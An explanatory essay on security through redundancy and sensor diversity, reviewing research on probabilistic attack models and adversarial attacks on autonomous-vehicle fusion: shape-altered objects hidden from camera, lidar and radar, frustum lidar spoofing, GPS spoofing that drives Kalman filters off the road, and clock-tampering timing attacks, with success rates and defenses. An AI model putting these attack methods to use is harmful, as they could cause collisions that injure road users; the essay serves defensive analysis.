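Other attacks take almost the same effort against 13 servers as against one. Attackers can take over computers around the internet and use them to flood every server with traffic, and distance doesn't stop them. Or they may discover a defect that opens a back door in all the servers, so that after breaking into one, they need hardly any extra work to break into the other 12. Running different software on different servers would help against the back door but not against the flood.

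The defender is worst off when an attacker can break into one server and use it to corrupt the whole set. Redundancy then makes the attack easier, because the attacker has 13 servers to try and needs only one. The servers and the distances between them are the same in every case, but depending on the attack, the effort can be 13 times that for a single server, about equal to it, or less.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), from the same research group, later quantified the case with separate passwords in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. They modelled a motor controller that receives each sensor reading over three encrypted channels and follows the majority. To sabotage the motor, an attacker has to forge messages on two channels. If there are T possible keys and the attacker can try t of them, the chance of success is τ = t/T when all the channels share one key. When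 each channel has its own key, the attacker does best to work on one channel until its key is found and then start on another, and the chance of finding two keys is about τ²/2.

An attacker who accepts a 20% chance of success needs more than three times as much effort against separate keys as against a shared one. The factor is almost ten for a 2% chance, but only two for certainty. Separate keys therefore add a lot of protection when the encryption is already fairly strong, but little when it is weak.

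The square in τ²/2 resembles the product rule, and here it does hold against a deliberate attacker. The formula is even more favourable to the defender than the one for accidents, in which two of three channels fail together with a probability of about 3p². This is because an attacker has to divide a fixed amount of effort among the channels, while bad weather affects them all at once.

The rule still holds because the defender picked the keys at random and kept them secret, so the attacker can only search for them. A sensor's weaknesses are not secret in this way, because they are much the same in every car of a given model, and an attacker can buy one and study it.

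Gashi and colleagues also consider an attacker who needs no search because they already know of a fatal flaw in one of the encryption products. Suppose one of five available products is flawed. A designer who uses a single product in all three channels has a 20% chance of picking the flawed one, which would let the attacker forge everything. If the designer uses three different products, the attacker can never control a majority of the channels, but the chance that they can read one rises to 60%. Most designers would accept that trade-off for a motor that could injure people.

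### Whether a deliberate attack has a probability

Many security specialists object to this reasoning because attackers act on purpose, so they consider it meaningless to give an attack a probability as if it were an accident. US nuclear regulation took a similar position. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals, including one that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission left sabotage out because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. A court later accepted the commission's reasoning when a citizens' group wanted sabotage included in a risk analysis (Environmental Law Reporter, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*).

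Littlewood and Strigini reply that the objection rests on a confusion between how a failure happens and when it happens. They had seen people make the same mistake about software for years. Because a program with a bug fails every time it receives a certain input, people concluded that software failures were "systematic" and had no probability. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the program's owner still faces a random series of failures. Similarly, an attacker may know exactly what he is doing while the system's owner has no idea when the next successful attack will come. The attacker is uncertain too, because he does not fully know the system.

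They say that the probability of a one-time event has to express strength of belief, since nobody can count repetitions. They do not expect the numbers to be accurate. The numbers are more useful for comparisons that hold over a wide range of assumptions, such as that one design will outlast another, and for setting out an expert's reasoning so that others can criticise it. They also ask what people mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure" without such reasoning, a question that is hard to answer.

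The reply shows that probability has a meaning here, but a meaningful probability can still be impossible to estimate. When Littlewood and Strigini apply the covariance identity to intrusion detectors, P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, and using the identity requires an estimate of it. They think this is feasible for vandalism by large crowds, which leaves plenty of data, but "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They also remark that the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers", which limits their method more than they acknowledge.

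### When attackers change the mix

Suppose two detectors together miss one in 10,000 attacks of a common type and half of the attacks of a rare type, which makes up 1% of the total. Overall, they miss about 0.5% of attacks. Once attackers notice the weakness and switch to the rare type, the detectors miss 50%, though neither detector has changed. The miss rates for each type are still correct, so Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure them separately remains sound. A defender who cannot predict the mix of attacks can ignore how common each type is and look for the highest miss rate among the types an attacker could actually use.

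Brown and Cox show that a forecast can change what attackers do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The third then becomes the most likely, which makes the forecast wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, and then any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

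Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders about where to spend money. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type B succeeded about twice as often as attacks of type A among both elite and ordinary attackers. Type A still had the higher overall success rate, 46% compared with 11%, because elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones most of the B attacks. Strengthening the defenses against A would push both groups towards B, which already works better for them.

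Their main example concerns two attack plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no defenses. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending against B alone. However, the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan would work, and drop it if not. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

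| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both would work. Defending heavily against A alone does worse in every row.)

Brown and Cox recommend listing what the attacker might know and choosing the defense whose largest expected loss is smallest, which here means defending lightly against both. This adds 60,000 expected deaths if the conventional prediction is right, and prevents almost 200,000 if the attacker is well informed. Each entry in the table still averages over whether an attack works, and the defender takes the worst case only over what the attacker knows and does. Parnell, another risk analyst, similarly argues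 in Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

Gashi and colleagues calculate how likely an attacker is to succeed if he goes ahead, and leave the question of whether he will to the intelligence services. Brown and Cox would object to a single figure, because the chance of success depends on how long the attacker is prepared to wait. A curve of success against effort partly meets the objection, since a designer can read it for a casual attacker or a very determined one. The encryption curve is easy to draw because the keys can be counted and finding one is assumed not to help with the next. Cameras and radars have no keys to count, so researchers have to build attacks on them and see how much effort it takes.

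## Single objects and shared inputs that defeat several sensors

A camera and a lidar work on different principles, but if both face the same van, its shape determines which pixels it fills in the image and where the laser pulses hit it. Someone who changes an object's shape therefore changes the data from both sensors, without having to time two attacks to coincide. The altered object is a common cause, like the tape on Flight 603, but someone designed it to affect both sensors.

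The sensors also rely on some of the same information inside the car. To combine their data, the software needs the car's location, the time of each measurement, and each sensor's position and orientation. If any of this is incorrect, the software can put accurate measurements in the wrong place or match them with the wrong measurements from other sensors.

### An object that camera and lidar both miss

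Before 2021, attacks on driving perception targeted either the camera or the lidar alone, and researchers widely recommended sensor fusion as a defense. They reasoned that some fusion rule can always use a sensor that escapes the attack to correct the rest. This works only if nobody can attack all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to test that assumption for automated driving.

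Cao and colleagues considered combining attacks that already worked on single sensors. Stickers can fool a camera, but they barely affect lidar because they don't change an object's shape. Lasers can fool a lidar, but nobody had studied whether they could fool the software that detects objects in camera images. Using stickers and lasers together would also cost more, be easier to notice and require precise synchronisation. To avoid these problems, they looked for a single way to fool both sensors and settled on changing the object's shape.

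Their software started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated the image and the point cloud it would produce. It then calculated which small changes in shape would make both detectors less likely to report the object, applied them, and repeated the process up to about 1,000 times.

Cao and colleagues tested the attack on detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, in four pairings of a lidar model with a camera model. For each type of object, they took 100 recorded road scenes in which the detectors found the normal version, then digitally inserted the altered version. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could have found it. The attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pairing. Objects designed for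 one pairing also worked against another about 75% of the time.

Random shape changes of about the same size succeeded only 8% of the time. A trial-and-error search that could not calculate which changes would help succeeded 9% of the time, with twice as many attempts. Ford and colleagues found a similar contrast in image classifiers, where a deliberate search uncovered errors that random changes rarely produced.

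There is less evidence from physical tests. Cao and colleagues printed an altered object at full size and drove a lidar-equipped car around it. The lidar model detected the object in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. They then lost access to the car, so they never ran the test with a camera. The lidar model also came from an older version of Apollo.

To test both sensors together, Cao and colleagues built a miniature road with a cone at 15% of full size. Camera and lidar both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. With a lidar model that the cone had not been designed for, both sensors missed it at 17, although that pairing also missed the normal cone at four. The test is good evidence that the effect survives printing and real sensors. However, the positions correspond to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres ahead of a real car, and Cao and colleagues give the braking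 distance at 25 miles per hour as 7 metres, so the test cannot show that a car would miss the cone while there was still time to stop.

In a simulator, Apollo drove along a single-lane road at 30 kilometres per hour. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped in all 100 runs with the normal cone. Each run repeated the same scene with small random variations, so the results are strong evidence that the failure is consistent on that road but provide little evidence about other roads.

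Cao and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software. They also tried some simple defenses. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate against one pairing from 100% to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. Retraining a camera model on altered objects cut the success rate against another pairing to 69%. They did not test either defense against an attacker who had adapted to it. They suggested that radar might make the attack harder but would not rule it out, because an object's shape also affects radar echoes.

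### Adding radar

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked all three sensors, with the same motive as Cao and colleagues. An attacker who combined the existing methods would need a separate operation for each sensor and would have to keep all of them aligned on a moving car for long enough to have an effect, which Zhu and colleagues called "almost mission impossible". They instead used a single type of object that transmits nothing and interferes with all three sensors through the way it reflects light and radio waves.

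Radar is vulnerable to this because it reports an object only when the echo is stronger than a threshold. Engineers cannot set the threshold very low, or the car would keep braking for background reflections. An attacker therefore only has to weaken the echo until it falls below the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues tested their attack and an earlier one, designed for camera and lidar, on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar data. The earlier attack never hid the target car from all three sensors, because the radar detected it every time. The new attack, which was planned with radar in mind, succeeded in 94% of cases, so radar gave very little protection against it.

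For their road test, they mounted a lidar, a camera and a radar on a Lincoln MKZ and drove it towards another car, from 30 metres away to 5. They repeated this many times in two locations, with and without the adversarial objects. The table gives the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the car ahead:

| | Lidar | Camera | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attack | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
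| With the attack | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

During the attack, the lidar missed the car in 96% of frames and the camera missed it in 93%. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss the car in 89% of frames (0.96 × 0.93). Both missed it in 90%, so the sensors may have failed almost independently during the attack. This gave the car no protection, because the objects made each sensor very likely to fail.

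The attack weakened at close range. No sensor detected the car ahead from more than 15 metres away, but between 10 and 5 metres at least one detected it in 24% of frames. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is too late to brake, and that tracking software may dismiss an object that appears in only a few frames as a false alarm. When they fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision at both locations. Without the attack, it stopped 8 metres short of the other car. The collisions occurred only in the software's planned drives, not between real cars.

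The attacker in this study has considerable advantages, because he knows the fusion system completely and can choose the road, the weather and the target car and prepare for them in advance. The attack depends heavily on this preparation. When Zhu and colleagues put the objects in random places and optimised everything else, the success rate dropped from 94% to 1%. However, the attacker needs only one success. Zhu and colleagues also reduced the success rate to about 50% by retraining the perception software to depend less on the places that the attack exploits.

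Both papers give some support to the modest claim that sensor diversity raises the cost of an attack. The security researchers judged that attacking each sensor separately would be too expensive and too hard to synchronise, and they worked to find an alternative. They didn't measure what separate attacks would have cost, so this is expert opinion. The alternative shifts much of the work to the design stage, where the attacker can work in private and without time pressure. If the design also works on other cars with the same software, the attacker can reuse it without repeating that work.

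### Later tests

Cao and colleagues had attacked systems that combine finished detections by fixed rules, and left learned fusion, in which a neural network merges the sensors' data, for later. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, reimplemented their method and tried it on two detectors with learned fusion, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, and on BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. They inserted altered traffic cones into recorded drives and counted a success when the detector's confidence that a cone was there fell below 0.3. They also developed a stronger attack of their own:

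| Detector | Sensors | Success of the 2021 method | Success of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 3% | 81% |
| DeepInteraction | Camera and lidar | 73% | 100% |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 42% | 85% |

The 3% comes from different software and a different test, so it is not quite a failure to replicate the 2021 result. Cui and colleagues required a single object to work wherever they inserted it. The two fusion detectors also combine the current lidar scan with nine or ten earlier ones, so an object missed in one scan may have left evidence in the others. Still, a method that had succeeded at least 91% of the time against Apollo and Autoware.AI hardly affected BEVFusion, so the earlier success rates do not carry over to every fusion system.

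BEVFusion is vulnerable too. The new method takes the earlier scans into account and changes an object's colouring as well as its shape. Against BEVFusion, changing only the colouring worked 23% of the time, changing only the shape 60%, and changing both 81%. Zhu and colleagues had also attacked BEVFusion in recorded scenes with optimised objects, and it detected only 8% of the target cars. In both studies, the attacker succeeded by designing the attack for BEVFusion.

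The attack on BEVFusion weakened at close range, as in the road test by Zhu and colleagues. When Cui and colleagues trained a version of the attack on several viewing angles, the detector's average confidence in the cone was 0.17 at 10 metres and 0.35 at 5 metres. They ran all of these tests digitally and left manufactured objects and real sensors to future work.

None of these three studies attacked a commercial self-driving system. Zhu and colleagues later presented their attack on a conference poster, using the same test car and no new vehicle experiment. Khan and colleagues name limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps in the field. The evidence from road tests of attacks on camera, lidar and radar together therefore comes largely from one research car, running software its builders had assembled from common components.

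In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an object that evades camera and lidar leads to a collision only if it does so reliably in every frame, and they count an attack as reliable only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames. The attack in Zhu and colleagues' road test only just meets this high standard overall, and it falls short between 10 and 5 metres, where its success rate was 76%. However, it may not be necessary to attack every sensor in some fusion systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that interfering with the camera alone seriously degraded camera-radar systems.

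### False positions

An attacker can also falsify information that the sensors' software depends on, instead of altering objects on the road. Lidar, for instance, depends on the car's estimate of its own movement. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres during each scan of a lidar that turns 20 times a second, so each part of the scan is taken from a slightly different place. Software corrects for this using an estimate of the car's path, based on satellite signals, inertial sensors and often the lidar or cameras as well. An attacker who corrupts that estimate can distort the corrected scan without tampering with the lidar.

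Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, simulated this with position errors of up to 10 centimetres and small orientation errors. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false detections. For the cars easiest to detect, the score fell from 47 to 0.2. They optimised the errors against one detector, but the same errors also reduced a second detector's score for cars from 80 to 45.

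Optimising the errors mattered less here than optimising the altered objects did. Optimised errors in position alone cut the first detector's score to 12, but random position errors of similar size already cut it to 17. The detector seems to have been fragile to almost any distortion of this kind.

There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker could do this on the road. Li and colleagues altered the path in recorded data rather than transmitting false satellite signals. The recordings had labels only twice a second, so the researchers treated each scan as lasting half a second, ten times longer than it really does. A constant error would only shift the whole scan. To distort it, the error has to change while the lidar is turning, and a real attacker would have a tenth of the time to change it. Many satellite receivers report a position no more than ten times a second, so a real scan might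 not include even one new report.

The false path also has to go undetected by the car's other sources of position. Li and colleagues accept that these could reveal errors of a metre or more, and rely on smaller ones going unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues class the attack as needing high precision, meaning reliable control over the error. Both detectors used lidar alone, so the distorted scan was not checked against camera images. The experiment shows that a false position can spoil lidar data, but whether false satellite signals could defeat a complete fusion system remains untested.

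### False times and calibration

The evidence for timing is stronger because researchers have tested it on fusion systems and a physical network. Cameras and lidars take measurements at different rates, so the fusion software has to match images to scans. It usually accepts a pair if their time stamps differ by less than a set tolerance. It does not check whether the image and the scan show the same moment.

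In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's data without changing its content. When the lidar data was one frame late, the score for cars fell from 84 to 10 for MVXNet, a camera-lidar detector, and from 89 to 31 for BEVFusion. Delaying the camera data had almost no effect on MVXNet, but a three-frame camera delay cut the accuracy of a different system, which tracks objects over time, by 73% for cars.

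The falls in the detection scores overstate how often the car would fail to notice another vehicle. The lidar used for the MVXNet test makes about ten scans a second, so one frame lasts a tenth of a second. In the earlier example, a delay that long put an obstacle three metres from its true position. The score can count such an error as a miss even though the detector has noticed the other vehicle. Shahriar and colleagues report that some detections shifted towards old positions and some objects were missing altogether.

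To show that an attacker could delay sensor data, the researchers built a small version of a car's internal network, with computers replaying recorded camera and lidar data. The network synchronizes its clocks but does not verify which device supplies the time. A rogue device took over as the time source, and the fusion computer began to pair camera images with lidar scans from different moments. In a separate simulation with Autoware, delayed data led to collisions and to braking for objects that were not there.

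This attack needs no object at the roadside, but the attacker has to get into the car's network, through physical access, a remote break-in or tampering during manufacture. Getting in is difficult, and an intruder who succeeds might find simpler ways to cause a crash. The attack's main advantage is that the data is genuine. Shahriar and colleagues argue that several existing defenses, which look for implausible objects or contradictions between sensors, would miss it because they do not check how old the data is.

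Sensors share calibration as widely as they share time. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), which presents a method for detecting calibration errors between camera and lidar, describes accurate calibration as critical to safety because fusion needs aligned data. An attacker who altered the calibration record would disturb every comparison between the two sensors, much as the knock to the lidar did in the earlier example. But the paper deals with errors in general and is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

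Needing to know how the sensors are calibrated can also make an attack harder. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes a coordinated attack that shows camera and lidar the same non-existent object. To make the two false signals agree, the attacker has to estimate the calibration between the sensors, which outsiders normally cannot see. An attacker who uses a real object does not need that estimate to make the signals agree, because both sensors detect the same object.

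## How the fusion rule decides how many sensors must be beaten

Cao and colleagues altered a cone so that both the camera and the lidar missed it, but many fusion systems would have failed to detect it even if only one sensor had missed it. If a car accepts an obstacle only when two sensors agree on it, an attacker can hide the obstacle by defeating one of the two. The number of sensors an attacker has to beat therefore depends on the fusion rule as well as on how many sensors the car carries.

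### Counting votes

Suppose a car has n sensors and accepts an obstacle when at least k of them report it. To fake an obstacle, an attacker has to fool k sensors. To hide a real one, the attacker has to leave no more than k − 1 sensors reporting it, which means silencing n − k + 1. The two numbers always have the same sum:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

Raising k makes phantom attacks harder and hiding attacks easier by the same number of sensors. With three sensors, the designer has these options:

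| Rule | Sensors to silence to hide a van | Sensors to fool to fake a van |
|---|---|---|
| One report is enough (k = 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Two sensors must agree (k = 2) | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree (k = 3) | 1 | 3 |

Hitting a real van is usually worse than braking for a phantom, although the driver behind may run into a car that brakes. This favors letting a single sensor trigger braking (k = 1), but ordinary false alarms count against it. If each of three sensors makes ten scans a second and independently reports a false obstacle in one scan out of 1,000, a car with k = 1 gets a false alarm about every half-minute. If two sensors must agree (k = 2), it gets one about every nine hours. Designers therefore have a good reason to require agreement even if they never think about attackers, but requiring it reduces the number of sensors an attacker has to silence to hide a real obstacle.

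An attacker must fool some number of sensors to fake an obstacle and silence some number to hide one. If the voting rule uses only yes-or-no reports from *n* sensors, these two numbers can't add up to more than *n* + 1. Let *a* be the smallest number of reports that can make the car accept an obstacle. The attacker can fake an obstacle by fooling the *a* sensors that send those reports, or hide one by silencing any *n* − *a* + 1 sensors, because the remaining *a* − 1 are never enough. A fourth sensor raises the maximum sum from four to five, and the designer has to choose which attack to make harder.

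### Combining measurements

Sensors also measure distances, and a fusion rule can use the fact that correct measurements lie close together. In 1990 the computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a classical method that does this. Each sensor supplies an interval that should contain the true distance, and the designer assumes that at most f of the n intervals are wrong. The method finds every distance that lies in at least n − f intervals, and returns the range from the smallest to the largest. Under that assumption, at least n − f intervals contain the true distance, so the range must contain it too.

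For example, suppose a van is 30 metres away. The lidar gives an interval of 29.8 to 30.2 metres, the radar gives 29 to 31, and an attacker controls the camera's interval. With f = 1, a camera interval of 50 to 58 metres has no effect, because only the lidar and radar intervals overlap. A closer camera interval, 30.1 to 38.1 metres, overlaps the radar's and widens the result from 29.8–30.2 to 29.8–31 metres. The attacker cannot push the result beyond the radar's interval. But if the attacker also controls the radar, both sensors can give 50 metres, and the result no longer includes the van's true position.

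Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, prove a similar guarantee for a car that measures its distance to the vehicle ahead with N sensors. If the attacker can falsify at most q sensors at a time, their method checks every group of N − q sensors and picks the group whose readings differ least from their average. That average is wrong by at most three times the largest error that ordinary noise causes, however extreme the false readings are. The guarantee holds only if q is less than half of N. Every method needs this condition, because if half the sensors read 30 metres and half read 50, there is no way to tell from the readings which half is correct.

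Both guarantees depend on how many sensors are beaten and leave out the cost of beating them. Suppose a car has three forward cameras, a lidar and a radar. An attacker has to beat three of the five sensors to have a majority, and a single printed patch in view of all the cameras might be enough. Yang and Lv justify their limit partly by the attacker's equipment, since a laser beam may be too narrow to hit two cameras at once. But an attacker can exceed that limit by buying a second laser, and the theorem does not account for its cost.

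### Lidar points that agree with the camera

Under voting, an attacker who wants to fake an obstacle does not always need false reports from k sensors. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that an attacker can sometimes use a true report from one sensor to support a false one from another.

In lidar spoofing, a device detects the lidar's pulses and fires its own laser back after a delay. The lidar records the flash as an echo, and the delay determines how far away the false point appears. The attacker in the study could add up to 200 false points, could not interfere with the camera, and knew nothing about the perception software.

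The first attack was a naive one that added a car-shaped cluster of lidar points without regard to the camera image. Three of the four fusion detectors tested generally accepted the phantom car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. For the other three, the camera image worked as a check on the lidar.

Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. A camera shows an object's direction but does not measure its distance, so the car in the image is consistent with lidar points anywhere along that line. They called this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped volume that the car's outline marks out in front of the camera. In one example, a car 25 metres away had returned 238 lidar points. Twenty false points, scattered at random about 7 metres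 behind it, were enough to make Frustum PointNet place the car there instead. The attacker moved the car by falsifying only the lidar data, even though Frustum PointNet's camera-first search appears to require agreement between the two sensors.

They simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on recorded drives, using the four fusion detectors and three lidar-only detectors. For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of the number of false points and their distance produced a phantom. At 35 metres, an attacker could also hide about half of the vehicles from every detector except EPNet. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% for naive attacks, because a vehicle counted as vulnerable if any of the many combinations worked, whereas an attacker on the road has to choose one in advance.

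A phantom in a single frame rarely matters, because tracking software filters out brief errors. So in one simulated case, Hallyburton and colleagues moved the false points slightly in each of ten frames over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false detections, and a car waiting across a junction appeared to be about a second from a collision. In another case, five frames were enough to make the car ahead on a motorway seem to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. In a simulator, they also made Apollo brake hard for a phantom. They had to edit recorded sensor data and then replay Apollo's commands, so the test shows that the attack can affect driving but does not measure how often it succeeds.

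According to Zhang and colleagues, newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes false echoes easier to reject. Researchers have still found attacks on some of these models. Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 metres difficult to create with modern equipment. A phantom further away that seems to approach is more feasible, because the software that predicts movements may predict an imminent collision.

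Zhang and colleagues also found a way to disrupt tracking without hiding real objects or adding fake ones. In a proof of concept on recorded data, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, which left the software too little data to predict the car's path. Because the car was detected throughout, a rule that only counts detections would not have flagged the attack.

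### When one sensor has most of the weight

Real fusion systems often give some sensors more weight than others. Suppose the lidar has three votes, the camera and radar have one each, and the car accepts an obstacle that gets at least three votes. An attacker can fake an obstacle by fooling the lidar alone. Silencing the lidar hides a real obstacle, because the camera and radar have only two votes between them. The camera and radar therefore add no protection against someone who can beat the lidar. Each attack requires beating one sensor, so the sum is two rather than four.

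Zhang and colleagues say that many of the attacks in their review require that the attacked sensor "dominates sensor fusion". Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, suggest that the frustum attack succeeded against Apollo because Apollo gives more weight to lidar. But their own experiments show that, in learned fusion, an attacker may not need to beat the dominant sensor.

A neural network can merge features from different sensors instead of counting votes. In a simple version, each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera and lidar features. If a patch in the image changes one camera feature by Δ, and the network gives that feature a weight of w, the fused feature changes by wΔ. In a vote, a sensor can change the total only by the number of votes it has, however wrong it is. In a weighted sum, the effect grows with Δ, so a small w offers little protection if the attacker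 can make Δ large.

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, which contributes less than lidar to locating objects in three dimensions. They scored detectors by mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their targets, BEVFusion-PKU, had a published score of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. They designed a 2-by-2.5-metre patch and digitally placed it on the road 7 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. In that scene, BEVFusion-PKU's score fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

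Doing without the camera had lowered the detector's score by 0.03, while a patch in the camera's view lowered it by 0.47. The two figures come from different tests, so the ratio between them means little, but a sensor that supplies misleading data can evidently do far more harm than a missing one. Under this attack, the detector would probably have done better with lidar alone.

The road patch also reduced the score of BEVFusion-MIT, a separate detector with a similar name, from 0.886 to 0.553, but it hardly affected the other four fusion models. Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the part of the network that processes images. In both vulnerable models, this part relates distant areas of an image to each other, so a patch on the road could affect the detection of a pedestrian some way off. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a design that works on small neighbourhoods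 of the image, the areas sensitive to attack shrank mostly to the objects themselves.

Putting the patch on the object worked against all six detectors. A patch one metre square on the back of a vehicle cut their average confidence in that vehicle from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold for reporting it. Detection of other objects barely changed. All of these tests used the same number of sensors, but whether beating the camera was enough depended on the image network and the position of the patch.

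The attacker in these tests had complete knowledge of the model, and the road patch had no effect at 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues also printed a patch, photographed it near three volunteers, and inserted the photographs into recorded drives that kept their original lidar data. The model's average confidence in detecting the volunteers fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The patch therefore still works after being printed and photographed with a real camera, but this test does not show that it would work against a moving car.

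### When the weights change while the car is driving

Software that locates the car usually adjusts its weights continuously. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, let x be the predicted position and z a satellite reading. P and R are their variances, which express how uncertain each is. The correction is

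new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

The filter also rejects outliers. It typically discards a reading if (z − x)² / (P + R) is greater than 3.841.

Uncertainty in the filter's prediction helps an attacker because the filter gives the satellite reading more weight and checks it less strictly. In an invented example, the prediction has a typical error of 10 centimetres and the satellite reading has one of 17. K is then 0.25 and the filter accepts readings up to 39 centimetres from its prediction, so a false reading can move the estimate by at most 10 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error grows to 30 centimetres, K rises to 0.75 and the limit to 68 centimetres, so one false reading can move the estimate by up to 51 centimetres.

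In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) looked for such moments in Apollo's localization software, which combines satellite positioning, inertial sensors and a lidar that matches its scans to a map. They took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched for the most damaging false satellite readings in each ten-second window. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack could not shift the estimated position by the 0.9 metres needed to take the car off a local road. The lidar corrected the estimate five times between satellite readings, which undid most of the damage.

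But in 14% of the windows, the attack could shift the position by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. The false readings pulled the estimate so far off that the lidar's correct positions failed the outlier test, and the filter stopped using them. Shen and colleagues called this a take-over. It happened mainly when the lidar's map matching and the filter's own estimate were unusually uncertain.

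An attacker cannot see those uncertainties but can watch the car. In Shen and colleagues' attack, the attacker follows the car and transmits satellite signals with a small constant error. If the car drifts about 30 centimetres from the middle of its lane, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker then multiplies the error with every new reading. In tests on the Apollo recording, with two minutes for each attempt, the attack took the car off the road 98% of the time and into the oncoming lane 97% of the time. With random errors, the rates were 3.7% and 0.2%. Neither the constant error alone nor the growing error alone succeeded more than about 14% of the time, so the attack depended on waiting for a vulnerable period before increasing the error.

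The highest success rates come from settings that the researchers selected after trying many. When they chose the settings in advance, the averages were 84% and 81%, which are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. They used recorded data and simulation, and assumed that no other part of the car would detect that it was leaving its lane. Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical about how well the attack would work in practice. They put the precision of satellite spoofing at about a metre in many cases, whereas the initial errors that worked best for Shen and colleagues were between 0.3 and 1.2 metres. They also expect cameras and other sources of position in newer vehicles to reduce the effect, and consider the need to spoof continuously the main bottleneck.

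### Forcing a car to rely on fewer sensors

In a take-over, the attacker gets the filter to reject a working lidar without touching the lidar. Any system that drops sensors it judges to be faulty may be open to a similar attack. Dropping them makes sense when failures are accidental, as with Weast's muddy camera, but each dropped sensor lowers the n in the voting formula. The number of sensors an attacker must beat to hide an obstacle and the number needed to fake one add up to four when the car has three sensors, but only two when it has one left. An attacker who beats that last sensor can do either.

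An attacker can start the process by openly disabling a sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that switches a lidar off with electromagnetic interference. An attacker can also make genuine data look false, and Hallyburton and colleagues found that this works against CARLO, a defense meant to remove fake objects from lidar data. CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, since they could not pass through a real car. If an attacker adds false points behind a real car, pulses appear to have gone through it, and CARLO deletes the car. With up to 200 random points, this worked in as many as 40% of cases at a distance of 50 metres.

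Comparing the sensors can reveal that something is wrong, but the car still has to determine which sensor is right, a problem Cheng and colleagues describe as unresolved. Yang and Lv's theorem explains part of the difficulty, because with two sensors "fewer than half" means none. To choose between a camera and a lidar that give different distances, the car needs a third source or some knowledge of how each sensor fails.

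A cautious designer might have the car stop whenever its sensors disagree. An attacker would then have to hide an obstacle from every sensor, but could stop the car by fooling just one. This is the k = 1 rule again, with the same weakness to phantoms. Stopping is usually safer than hitting something, but less so in the fast lane of a motorway, and it suits an attacker who only wants to block the road. Zhang and colleagues list trapping a car at a junction indefinitely among the attacks nobody has yet explored. A compromise is to keep driving on the remaining sensors, slowly enough to allow for their weaknesses.

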